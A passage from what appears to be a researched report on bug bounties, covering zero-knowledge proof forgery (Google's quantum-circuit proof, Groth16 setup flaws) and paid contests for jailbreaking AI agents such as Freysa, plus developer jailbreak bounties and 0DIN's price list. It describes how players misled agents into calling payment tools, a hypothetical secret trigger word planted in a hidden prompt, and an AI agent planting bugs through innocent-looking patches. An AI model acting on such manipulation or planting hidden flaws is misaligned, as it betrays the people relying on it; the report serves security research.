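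That listing also requires proof of the researcher's identity, which is hard to reconcile with a contract that pays whoever submits a valid proof. A project could accept proofs only from people it has already identified, but that would exclude anonymous researchers, who have the most trouble enforcing a promise in court.

The preparation required probably matters too. Before anyone finds a flaw, the project has to write a predicate that covers theft, frozen deposits and whatever else it fears, and lock up the full reward. Half of the critical flaws that projects paid for through Immunefi earned $20,000 or less. For a reward of that size, most researchers would probably rather send the exploit and risk not being paid than spend days on a proof. The combined sale makes more sense for the researcher with the $10 million exploit, but only if the project has already written the predicate and locked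 up the reward.

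## Google's hidden quantum circuit and the forged proof

In March 2026 Google used a zkVM to prove that it knew a more efficient quantum circuit for breaking the signatures that protect Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts. The case involved no sale or payment. Within about two months, outsiders had forged the proof and rediscovered the circuit.

### What Google announced

The owner of a Bitcoin or Ethereum account signs transactions with a private key, a secret number of up to 256 bits. The matching public key is a point on an elliptic curve called secp256k1. The owner's software computes it by adding together copies of a fixed point on the curve, with the private key as the number of copies. Shortcuts make this fast, but ordinary computers have no practical way to work backwards from the public key. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could recover the private key with Shor's algorithm,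 published in 1994, and then sign transactions as the owner. No such machine exists yet, so researchers try to estimate how large it would have to be.

Estimates of the resources needed for a quantum attack on elliptic curve cryptography mostly count logical qubits, which are the machine's error-corrected units of memory, and Toffoli gates, its most resource-intensive basic operations. The number of Toffoli gates largely determines the running time. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the attack needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Error correction would raise the total to just under half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. Such a machine could find a key in about nine minutes if it had done half the work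 in advance. Bitcoin adds a block every ten minutes on average, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment while it was still pending.

Most of the team worked at Google Quantum AI, with co-authors from Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation. Google had published its earlier circuits in full, but the team withheld the new ones because attackers might use them before blockchains had switched to new signatures. An estimate without evidence could needlessly frighten people out of cryptocurrencies, so the team published a zero-knowledge proof instead, on March 30 according to Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat*. Babbush and colleagues say earlier researchers had apparently only tried the technique on flaws that were already public.

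### What the proof covered

Google proved that it had a circuit for one part of the attack, a single addition of points on the curve. Most of the computation in Shor's algorithm goes into these additions, and Google's version does 28 of them.

| | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| One addition, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| One addition, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
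| Whole attack, fewest qubits | 1,200 | 90 million |
| Whole attack, fewest gates | 1,450 | 70 million |

Anyone can check the step from one addition to the whole attack. Each addition also needs table lookups that use about 197,000 gates, so 28 additions with the first circuit take 28 × (2,700,000 + 197,000), or about 81 million gates, which is within the stated 90 million. The lookups also add 16 qubits. The estimates of physical qubits and minutes depend on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof doesn't cover.

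The gate count for one addition is easy to mistake for that of the whole attack. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) starts by making this mistake, which understates the total about thirtyfold.

Google wrote a guest program for SP1, the zkVM made by Succinct, that does the following:

1. It reads the hidden circuit and publishes its hash, which commits Google to that circuit.
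2. It generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own bytes.
3. It simulates the circuit on each input and stops with an error if any answer is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits and gates and checks that they are within the stated limits.

Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but Google's belongs to a restricted type that they can.

The second step prevents a cheat from picking inputs on which a faulty circuit happens to work, because any change to the circuit also changes the tests. If a circuit gives wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests is at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130, so trying variations until one passes is hopeless. An error rate of up to 1% is acceptable because it would make Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time.

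SP1's standard proofs might leak hidden inputs, so Google wrapped its proof in Groth16, an older system that is zero-knowledge. Babbush and colleagues note the irony that Groth16 also relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge the proof Google used to warn about such machines.

### A better circuit that didn't exist

On April 17, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). The claimed circuit used 1,164 qubits, no Toffoli gates, and 8.3 million total operations, compared with Google's 17 million. Google's original verification software accepted the proof, but the circuit would not have worked on a quantum computer. Keegan Ryan, who made the proof, had exploited two mistakes in Google's guest program.

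Ryan was able to hide the Toffoli gates because the guest mistakenly read the circuit as raw bytes without checking that they were well formed, presumably to save proving time. Each operation in a circuit has a code from 0 to 17. The guest looks up this code twice, once to select which counter to increase and once to select what to do to the qubits. The compiler had turned each lookup into a table of memory addresses. Ryan used codes above 17, which made the guest read past the end of the first table and into the second. It then jumped to the instructions for a Toffoli gate and skipped the counter. As a result, the guest reported zero Toffoli gates for a circuit that used almost 6 million.

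The other mistake allowed operations that are impossible on a quantum computer. A Toffoli gate flips a target qubit if two control qubits are both 1. The guest didn't check that these were three different qubits. If one qubit is used for all three, a 1 becomes a 0 and a 0 stays a 0, so the gate erases the qubit's value. Quantum gates have to be reversible, so much of the difficulty of designing a circuit is cleaning up temporary values without erasing them. Ryan could skip that work and build the addition from ordinary logic.

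The result still needed 1,288 qubits, more than Google's 1,175. Ryan got below Google's count by combining two published methods for the most demanding step, so that numbers that shrink during the calculation share space with numbers that grow.

SP1 worked correctly. Its proof correctly showed that Google's compiled program had finished running on some hidden input and published those three figures. To conclude that the figures describe a real circuit, one must also assume that the program checks circuits properly. Nobody could have detected the problem from the proof, because a forged proof looks the same as an honest one. A claim of zero Toffoli gates would make an expert suspicious, but a forger who claimed a 10% improvement on Google might well have been believed.

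Google fixed the program, and the April 17 version of its paper contains new proofs for the same circuits. Trail of Bits says the bugs don't affect Google's scientific claims. Before the fix, though, a sceptic had to take Google's word that it hadn't exploited the bugs itself.

Ryan found the mistakes because Google had published its simulator with good documentation. Keeping a guest program private would make this kind of attack harder to prepare, but sellers need the program to make their proofs, and buyers need to know what a proof means.

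### Two months of secrecy

On June 1 André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that nearly matched Google's. Their code is public. According to Ivezic's comparison, one addition takes either 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, or 1,446 qubits and 1.9 million gates. The circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly 10% fewer gates.

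Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement a year earlier, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, explains that the team had wanted to publish openly until others questioned whether that was wise. The proof was a compromise, and the team didn't expect the secret to last the year. The part of adding two points that takes the most computing resources is a multiplication, and the team had already published a way to do it with fewer qubits in a paper on an unrelated algorithm. Schrottenloher read that paper and worked out the rest.

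Gidney thinks the secret would have come out anyway, for two reasons. Announcing a hidden solution draws attention to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing this could easily multiply the number of people working on it by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, since nobody has to worry about wasting months on something impossible. Gidney also argues that criminals and governments can learn from such proofs whom to threaten for the answer, and he concludes that "we should just publish openly."

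The proof may also have done little to raise confidence in the estimates. Ivezic, who advises companies on quantum risks, wrote in June that Schrottenloher's circuits had moved them from "claimed but unverifiable" to confirmed. Google had intended its proof to make them verifiable in March.

A researcher selling an exploit has an advantage over Google because she needs to keep her secret only until she is paid. That could take days, and two months would be plenty. However, the buyer has far more reason to search for the exploit than most readers of Google's paper had to design a circuit, and can set AI agents to work at once. Gidney's warning about threats also applies to the researcher. If she publicly attaches her name to a proof that she can take $10 million, thieves could target her. She should send the proof privately and, if she can, anonymously.

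### Weaknesses below the guest program

A project can accept a forged proof even if its guest program has no bugs, because the program depends on several layers of other people's software.

Libraries are the nearest of these. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a bug in a library for guest programs that run on OpenVM, another zkVM. The library performed a pairing check, a calculation that programs use to verify certain signatures and proofs. To save work, it accepted a hint from the prover but didn't test it properly, so a dishonest prover could make any such check succeed. An AI auditing tool found the bug, people confirmed it, and OpenVM has fixed it.

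The compiler can also introduce bugs. Tan and colleagues, whose AI agent planted bugs through innocent-looking patches, describe an application that edits signed photographs and proves that it made only the stated changes. The agent's patch added a faster way to brighten or darken a picture. The source code was correct, but for one setting the compiler mistranslated a comparison, and the program certified the original picture as the darkened one. A mathematical proof that the source code was correct wouldn't have revealed the bug.

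Tan and colleagues found evidence that these bugs rarely affect programs by accident. They built 13 existing guest programs with faulty and repaired compilers. The compiled files were identical in 447 of the 552 combinations of program and bug, and the team found no difference in results in the rest. Deliberate attacks were also difficult. The agent succeeded in only 12 of 366 attempts, although an attacker needs only one success and can choose which project to target.

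The zkVM itself may have missing equations. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs by running programs with known answers and introducing errors into the prover's computation partway through. It found 11 bugs in three of the systems. Eight could make a zkVM reject correct results, and three let it accept false ones. The worst was in RISC Zero, which zkPoEX uses. The team got a valid proof that dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0, when the correct remainder is 2. They had made the prover divide 7 by itself, and no equation checked that it had used the right number. The same gap affected every instruction that combines two stored values and saves the result in a third location. RISC Zero paid a $50,000 bounty and moved all its clients to a repaired version.

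Wen and colleagues later found their 14 new bugs in four of the same six systems, including one in RISC Zero. RISC-V processors have one storage slot that must always hold zero, and three systems had independently made the mistake of letting other values be written there. Wen and colleagues also collected 37 older bugs, of which 28 could let a dishonest prover get a false result accepted. Their tool detected 25 of the 37 but missed seven of the nine in SP1 and four of the five in RISC Zero, so its failure to find new bugs in SP1 is weak evidence that SP1 is safe.

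Below the zkVM is the proof system, the mathematics that turns these equations into a short proof. In September 2026 a thief used a forged withdrawal to empty a contract belonging to Payy, a payments company. The bug was in Barretenberg, the proof software Payy relied on. Tan and colleagues put the loss at about $1.9 million and say that Payy's own equations were correct. White reports in *Payy Network bridge fully drained of $1.8 million* that Payy initially ruled out a stolen key but didn't say what had happened.

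The curve underlying the proof system can also fail. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation's December 6 warning about BN254 concerns attacks with today's computers, though Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe. SP1's Groth16 proofs also use BN254, so it may now be possible to forge a proof of Google's claim without a bug in the guest program or a quantum computer. Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, publicly urged people to assume that the curve is broken. This time the public got no proof of the hidden weakness and has to take the foundation's word for it.

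### The missing step at Veil Cash and FoomCash

The last layer is the contract that verifies proofs on the blockchain. It failed in the two cases zkSecurity described, where developers skipped the final step of Groth16's setup. Veil Cash lost 5 ether, and friendly hackers took $1.5 million from FoomCash.

The mistake made forgery almost trivial. A Groth16 proof consists of three points on a curve, *A*, *B* and *C*. The contract accepts them if

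e(*A*, *B*) = e(α, β) · e(*X*, γ) · e(*C*, δ).

Here e is the pairing operation, *X* is a point computed from the public claim, and the Greek letters are public values from the setup. The setup's final step is supposed to make δ a random value that nobody can relate to γ. Without that step, δ and γ are equal. A forger can then set *A* = α, *B* = β and *C* = −*X*. The last two terms cancel, both sides equal e(α, β), and the contract accepts the proof. This works for any claim, and the forger needs no secret and hardly any computing power.

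### What a forged claim would take from a bounty

Google lost nothing when Ryan forged a proof, because no money depended on it. If a forger instead claimed an automatic $1 million bounty on the $10 million contract, the project would find out when it decrypted the file and saw nothing useful, and by then the payment would be irreversible. A researcher with a real exploit would find the bounty empty, and the flaw would still be there. If an accepted claim also paused the contract, the forger would shut down the project's business as well.

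The guest program is probably the most dangerous layer for such a bounty. Many people have reason to look for flaws in SP1, since Wen and colleagues cite more than $5.5 billion in systems that rely on it. A thief who found one could aim for more than $1 million. A bounty's guest program is custom software that few people will read, and a bug in it may be worth money only to someone who wants to rob that bounty. Google's program came from an expert team and still had serious mistakes, and Ryan had a forged proof 18 days after the announcement.

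### Ways to limit the damage

Audits find many of these bugs. Of the 37 older bugs that Wen and colleagues collected, 25 appeared in professional audit reports. But auditors had examined RISC Zero before Hochrainer and colleagues found that it would accept a wrong remainder. For a bounty, the auditors should closely check any place where the guest trusts hidden input to save time. Google's program ran thousands of simulations, so shortcuts were tempting, but a program that runs one exploit can usually run the extra checks too.

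A project could also test its system with bait, much as Oasis did with its bitcoin. Before opening the real bounty, it would publish the same guest program and verifier with a small reward for proving a theft from a contract that has no way to send money out. Nobody could honestly claim that reward, so any accepted proof would be a forgery. However, someone who could forge proofs might ignore the small reward and wait for the $1 million bounty.

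**A second proof system** helps only where the two systems differ. Running the same guest program on SP1 and RISC Zero would stop most forgeries that depend on one zkVM's missing equations. It wouldn't stop Ryan's trick of using one qubit in three roles, because the guest program would have the same bug on both. The two systems often share a compiler too. Tan and colleagues found that nearly as many of their compiler bugs produced wrong results on another zkVM, Jolt, as on SP1, with considerable overlap. If both systems finish with a Groth16 proof on BN254, breaking that curve would break both. Hydra has the same problem, since extra versions are worth paying for only if they fail in different ways. A second guest program written by a separate team would add more protection than a second zkVM, but the project would have to pay for both programs.

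**A cap** limits the loss directly. The contract could pay $50,000 automatically and hold the other $950,000 until someone has run the exploit. After the automatic payment, it would close to new claims until the project reopened it, so that a forger couldn't claim repeatedly. Most critical flaws on Immunefi earn less than $50,000, so the automatic payment would cover them in full. It would guarantee the researcher with the $10 million exploit only 5% of her reward.

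A delay protects the whole sum only if someone can stop the payment. Suppose the researcher submits her proof and reveals the key, and the contract waits a week before paying. The project decrypts the file and runs the exploit on a private copy of the blockchain. If the exploit fails, the project objects. But an unrestricted right to object would bring back the original problem, in which projects read an exploit and then refuse to pay.

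The contract could require the project to publish the encrypted file with any objection. The key is already public, so anyone could then decrypt the file and run it against the block named in the proof. Publishing a worthless file wouldn't harm an honest project, but a project that lied about a real exploit would be publishing evidence against itself and, if it hadn't yet fixed the flaw, giving thieves a working attack. An arbitrator would still have to decide who gets the money, but an engineer could probably determine in an afternoon whether the file empties the contract.

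## Freysa and Teeception: prize money for breaking an AI agent

Oasis's bitcoin challenge needed no proof or arbitrator, because anyone who broke the enclave could take the bitcoin. Several crypto developers have run similar contests with AI agents, which are language models connected to software that acts on their output. The agent controls some money and is instructed not to give it away. Anyone who persuades it to send the money keeps it. These contests are the closest existing equivalent to an automatic bounty for jailbreaks.

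### How Freysa worked

Freysa opened on November 22, 2024. Players paid to send messages to an agent, also called Freysa, that guarded a pool of ether on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum. The operator's standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, were never to release the money. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, is sceptical of such challenges when they hide the prompt, but notes that anyone could inspect Freysa's prompt and source code.

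The first message to Freysa cost $10, and each later one cost 0.78% more, up to a limit of $4,500. At that rate, the 300th message cost about $100. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 70% of the fees went into the prize pool. Some players posed as security auditors, and others appealed to trust between humans and machines.

In all, 195 players sent 482 messages before one of them won. The winner, known as p0pular.eth, got the model to approve the transfer by misleading it about the purpose of its payment function. Willison puts the price of the last message at $444.36 and the prize at about $45,000. The Block's figures are slightly higher, perhaps because ether's dollar price was changing.

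Two more rounds followed within weeks. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives their rules and prizes:

| Round | How to win | Highest message fee | Share of fees added to pool | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act I | Get the agent to release the money | $4,500 | 70% | $47,316 |
| Act II | Much the same | $20 | 70% | $12,920 |
| Act III | Get the agent to say "I love you" | $200 | 80% | $20,843 |

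In later rounds, players no longer attacked a prompt. In Act IV, they competed for points through AI "twins", according to Christopher in the crypto newsletter Bankless.

### A tool call as the predicate

A language model only produces text, so a developer who wants it to act gives it a list of functions it can request. Each request is known as a tool call, and ordinary software detects it and runs the function. Freysa's model could call a function named `approveTransfer`, which made the software send the prize pool to whoever had written the latest message.

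An attack therefore succeeded as soon as the model called `approveTransfer`. The model's instructions forbade every payment, so nobody had to read the conversation to decide whether it had misbehaved. As in Hydra, carrying out the attack on the real system both claimed the reward and triggered its payment, so the winner didn't have to submit the exploit or an invoice afterwards.

Few useful agents have such an absolute rule. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a contest in which people tried to make a payment agent in a simulated bank send money to the wrong recipient. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks against 14 models. At one level of the contest, the agent could pay a single approved recipient if the request met certain conditions. The models requested a transfer in 27,757 of 34,972 runs, but only 25 runs sent money to anyone else. A bounty that rewarded every transfer request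 would have paid out more than a thousand times for each real breach.

Checking the recipient fixes most of this, though it would miss an attacker who used a false story to get money sent to an approved recipient. But a program that can check the recipient after a payment can usually check beforehand and block the payment. Uchibeke, whose company develops such a check, tested it at the three levels that allowed payments only to approved recipients. Money went to someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it.

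The contest's top prize of $5,000 went unclaimed, but at that level the check blocked every transfer, so a player would have had to get past the check as well as the model. When Uchibeke removed the check, 5,362 of 22,320 runs ended in a payment, largely because the prompt at that level included an instruction to call the payment tool.

A bounty based on tool calls has limited value to a developer because the rules that are easiest to test automatically are often also the easiest to enforce in code. Freysa's owners, for example, could have protected the money completely by leaving out the payment function.

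### What Freysa's players had to trust

Freysa's payments ran on a blockchain, but its operator ran the model on a separate server because it would be far too expensive for every computer on the network to repeat a large model's calculations. Players could read the published code but couldn't confirm that the server was running it. A dishonest operator could have kept collecting fees by changing an approval into a refusal, or arranged for a friend to win. There is no sign that Freysa's operator did either, and three rounds ended in payouts.

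Freysa later moved its sensitive operations into enclaves. By February 2025, changes to its software needed approval from a minimum number of committee members, according to onchainlu's *Freysa*. The agent still relied on people to pay for its API keys, the access codes for outside services. If the model runs on another company's servers, an enclave can record the message it sent and the reply it received, but players must trust that company to have used the stated model.

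### Teeception's enclaves and its defenders

Nethermind, a blockchain software company, created the code repository for Teeception on November 28, 2024, six days after Freysa opened. Its two main changes to Freysa's idea were to run the agent in an enclave and to let anyone supply the prompt and the prize. Nethermind's *Teeception* (2024) describes the following rules.

1. A defender writes a prompt, launches an agent with it, and funds a bounty in STRK, a cryptocurrency.
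2. Attackers pay a fee for each attempt to break the agent.
3. An attacker who succeeds receives the whole bounty.
4. The defender earns 20% of the fees for as long as the prompt holds, and gets the bounty back if nobody has broken it by the deadline.

The enclave protects the attacker from a defender who doesn't want to pay. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains the method as applied to a different agent. The wallet's private key, like the key to Oasis's bitcoin, never leaves the enclave, so the developers can't move the money unless they break the hardware's security.

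According to an early copy of the documentation for Nethermind's *Teeception*, system prompts would be encrypted. This creates a risk that Freysa's public prompt avoided. A defender could include a secret instruction such as "approve the transfer if the message contains the word tangerine". After other people had paid to attack the agent, an accomplice could send that word and collect the bounty. If part of the fees went into the bounty, as in Freysa, the defender would make a profit. The attestation would still be genuine, because the enclave would have run the approved software with the prompt it received.

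The rules also don't require the agent to be useful. A defender could tell it to answer every message with "no" and would earn more fees the longer it held out. A company testing a customer service agent has a harder task, since the agent must refuse attackers and still help customers.

It is unclear whether Teeception ever opened to the public. Early documentation called it "not yet functional". A later version lists the enclave software, the contracts and a Twitter bot as complete, but the website and user interface as 70% finished. The last code change was on June 27, 2025, and there appears to be no public record of a payout.

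### Contests that went live, and prototypes

Three later projects appear to have got further. JailbreakMe, from early 2025, let people launch their own agents, often with a secret phrase for players to extract. The model under attack also decided who had won, by calling a success or failure function. A player could ignore the secret and try to persuade the model to declare success. An ordinary text search for the phrase would have been a safer test.

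The largest of these contests was King Arthur, an agent with its own wallet on the Solana blockchain. Stormrae (2026), the company that ran it, said in a press release that 14,959 people had sent 64,526 prompts and that five of them had won more than $28,000 in total. That is about one win per 12,900 prompts. As in Freysa, 70% of what players paid went into the prize pool. If the pool had no other funding and the winners emptied it, a prompt cost about 60 cents on average.

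Sui Sentinel looks most like a commercial bug bounty. It began as a hackathon entry that won third place in its track, according to Sui (2025). The company's pitch deck says it went live on the Sui blockchain in February 2026. A business posts an agent and funds a reward, attackers pay for each message, and a second AI model acts as a jury. Sui Sentinel's *AI Agent Security Through Economic Incentives* (2025) explains that an enclave signs each of the agent's replies and a contract checks the signature. The business also receives an audit report containing all the attacks. The deck doesn't say how much the platform has paid out.

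Attackers on Sui Sentinel still have to trust the defender, although the deck promises "No trust required". The form for launching an agent asks the defender to write the agent's hidden instructions, the goal that attackers see, and the jury's instructions for judging success. The enclave can show that the jury model ran as intended, but not that the defender's instructions to it were fair. An attacker who meets the public goal could still lose if the jury's instructions contain an extra condition.

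Other designs come from hackathons and have little or no record of use:

- InjectMe (2026) has contracts running on a blockchain called 0G. It uses commit-and-reveal against front-running, and several operators who have put down deposits must confirm the result. In one mode the defender funds the whole prize and attempts are free.
- HackAgent (2025) lets researchers attack an agent with their own software instead of typing each message, and uses an AI judge.
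- ETHGuardian offers agents of increasing difficulty, each of which holds a wallet that players try to empty.

### Who pays, and for what

Most of Freysa's prize came from the losing players, whereas in an ordinary bug bounty the software's owner pays for information about a flaw. By the published formula, the 482 messages cost about $53,000 in total, more than the prize. HackAgent's developers complain that in contests of this type, platforms fund the bounties themselves to collect attacks, and the people whose agents need testing aren't involved.

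The fees also made the contest partly a gamble. A researcher can test a smart contract exploit before claiming a bounty. A Freysa player who paid $444 for a message when the prize was $45,000 needed about a 1% chance of winning to break even, and 481 messages had already failed. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a message that fails once may work the next time. According to Starlog's *Freysa*, a summary of the game's code, the model's input also included earlier players' attempts, so each new message changed the game.

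Skill still mattered, because the prompt was public and a player could practise on a private copy of the agent if they had access to the same model. Practice is much harder when the prompt is secret. Freysa's rules also allowed a payout without a successful attack. Starlog reports that after 1,500 messages, the game would have ended if an hour passed without a new one, with 10% of the pool going to the last sender and the rest shared among all the players.

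A bounty is also supposed to give the owner time to fix a flaw before others learn about it. Freysa's players could read one another's messages, and Teeception planned to take attempts through public Twitter posts, so nobody received a private report. Freysa's first pool was already empty, so the winning message could do it no further damage, but anyone could then try the same trick on other agents.

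How much that matters depends on how well attacks carry over from one model to another. When Uchibeke replayed 2,809 full conversations from the restricted levels, 73 caused a forbidden payment on at least one of the 14 models, and none did so on more than five. Publishing a successful attack may therefore endanger fewer other products than one would expect. For the same reason, a developer learns less about its own model from an attack on someone else's.

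Freysa differs from a jailbreak bounty mainly in its target. Its players had to make a model break one instruction in its prompt, and a computer could detect immediately when they had succeeded. AI developers worry more about answers that help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. Such an answer is only text, so a judge has to decide whether it is accurate, detailed enough to be dangerous, and more useful than what a search engine would find.

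The security company Gray Swan offered $171,800 in prizes in a 2025 contest for attacks on AI agents. AI systems judged the attempts and human experts heard appeals, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). AI judges can miss even simple violations. Uchibeke had two models read the transcripts from the simulated bank and compared their verdicts with the record of payments. One model found 99.1% of the forbidden transfers, but the other missed more than a third.

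## How AI developers and brokers pay for jailbreaks

The AI developers that pay for jailbreaks mostly want ones that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The developer decides whether a model's answer is dangerous enough to count. Few developers run such programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. A researcher can also sell jailbreaks to 0DIN, Mozilla's broker for flaws in AI models, or compete for prizes in Gray Swan's contests.

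### Lists of dangerous questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both look for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past a model's safety measures across many topics. A jailbreak that works on only one question is less dangerous, because making a weapon takes many steps and an attacker would probably need help with several of them.

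To test for this, the companies write a fixed list of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early bounty in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a model to answer ten such questions. A jailbreak counted only if the model answered all ten in detail. A list is clearer than a rule against "harmful output", but it isn't a predicate a computer can check.

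In 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt. The prompt had to work in a new chat and avoid triggering the company's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the reward but cut the list to five biology questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. From July 28 it covered only GPT-5.6, and OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about later changes, so outsiders can't be sure which models it covers now.

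Applicants to OpenAI's programme give their name, affiliation and experience. Those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement, which under the April terms covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. OpenAI may choose to pay a smaller amount for partial success.

Anthropic's programme is also invite-only. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 through the bounty platform HackerOne for defeating its classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Later that month Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4 and other safeguards, but its public notice listed no reward. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants may not discuss a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after it has been fixed.

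Anthropic has published some results from a separate public bounty on Claude Fable 5, the model it released in June 2026. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks.

### An unpaid channel with a public scale

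Anthropic's newest reporting channel, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, has much looser terms. It followed a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

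Anthropic then opened an unpaid HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that anyone can submit without signing an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers.

Anthropic has also published a draft scale for grading these jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things:

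- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

Graders may raise the resulting level but not lower it. This would partly protect a researcher from a buyer who wanted to downgrade a finding, although Anthropic still assigns the four scores.

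The grade also depends on the date. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. If a developer used this scale to set rewards, a researcher could lose money while waiting for a decision, even if the rules stayed the same.

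### Where jailbreaks are out of scope

Most bug bounties at AI companies cover stolen data, hijacked accounts and similar security flaws, but not jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers to its private campaigns. Anthropic excludes them from its public security bounty and gives an email address for reporting them.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them too, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it asks people to use the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method, and that Google didn't promise a reply. They also dispute Google's reason, since some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from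 a few examples.

SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

### Mozilla's price list

0DIN, short for 0Day Investigative Network, buys flaws in other companies' models, including those of developers that don't pay for jailbreaks themselves. Almost any adult can sell to it, except people in countries under US sanctions and anyone who works for Mozilla or for the maker of the affected product. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists these prices:

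| Flaw | Price |
|---|---|
| Getting a model to reveal its system prompt | $100 |
| Getting past a model's safeguards | $500–$1,000 |
| Escaping the restricted environment where a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Planting harmful or misleading data in what a model reads or writes | $5,000 |
| Extracting a model's learned parameters | $15,000 |

The second row covers ordinary jailbreaks, for which 0DIN pays at most a fiftieth of OpenAI's reward for a universal one. It refuses some kinds, such as jailbreaks of Claude models that only produce information about illegal drugs. The last price looks low, since a company's competitors would presumably pay far more than $15,000 for a copy of its best model.

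0DIN has an unusual way to reduce the researcher's risk of disclosing first. The researcher can send a short summary that names the affected models, and within three business days 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would pay. The researcher then decides whether to send the details. This helps when a flaw's value depends mostly on its category, but a summary vague enough to protect the method can't show that the method works.

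The estimate isn't binding either. 0DIN takes about two weeks to validate a full report, and its staff decide the reward. The researcher has to provide government identification and sign a contract, and 0DIN pays within 30 days of the signing. 0DIN has already read the jailbreak before the contract is signed, and its terms let it use anything people submit.

After signing, 0DIN sends the developer an overview of the flaw, and the developer can ask for the full report. The researcher must keep quiet until 0DIN publishes the details, which it does once it decides the flaw no longer matters for mainstream models.

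0DIN says in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that it held 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 before the publicised one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Anthropic's bounty, because 0DIN buys jailbreaks for many kinds of restricted content. As a broker, it also has a commercial reason to emphasise how many it holds.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan pays for large numbers of jailbreaks through contests. Its 2025 contest for attacks on AI agents ran from March 8 to April 6, with funding from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 29, and every model failed some of the time. Gray Swan paid out the full $171,800 in prize money, less than $3 per successful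 attempt.

Players had to make simulated shopping or finance assistants break their instructions, for example by leaking a password or buying something without permission. Few of those successes would have earned much in a bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks. Experts from the British institute and its US counterpart calibrated the AI judges and heard appeals against their decisions. Neither institute was selling the models, so this is the only paid route here in which someone other than the buyer heard disputes.

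Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how the prize money was divided. Half of it, $86,000, went to the players who broke the most combinations of model and task. At least four players tied for first place with 924 each and were ranked by speed. Another $45,000 came in three pools of $15,000, each split equally among the successful attacks in one period, so nobody knew what a success was worth until the period ended. The rest rewarded newcomers, the first players to complete a whole set of tasks, and examples of models refusing harmless requests. Anyone who earned less than $100 wasn't paid until winnings from later contests took them over that amount.

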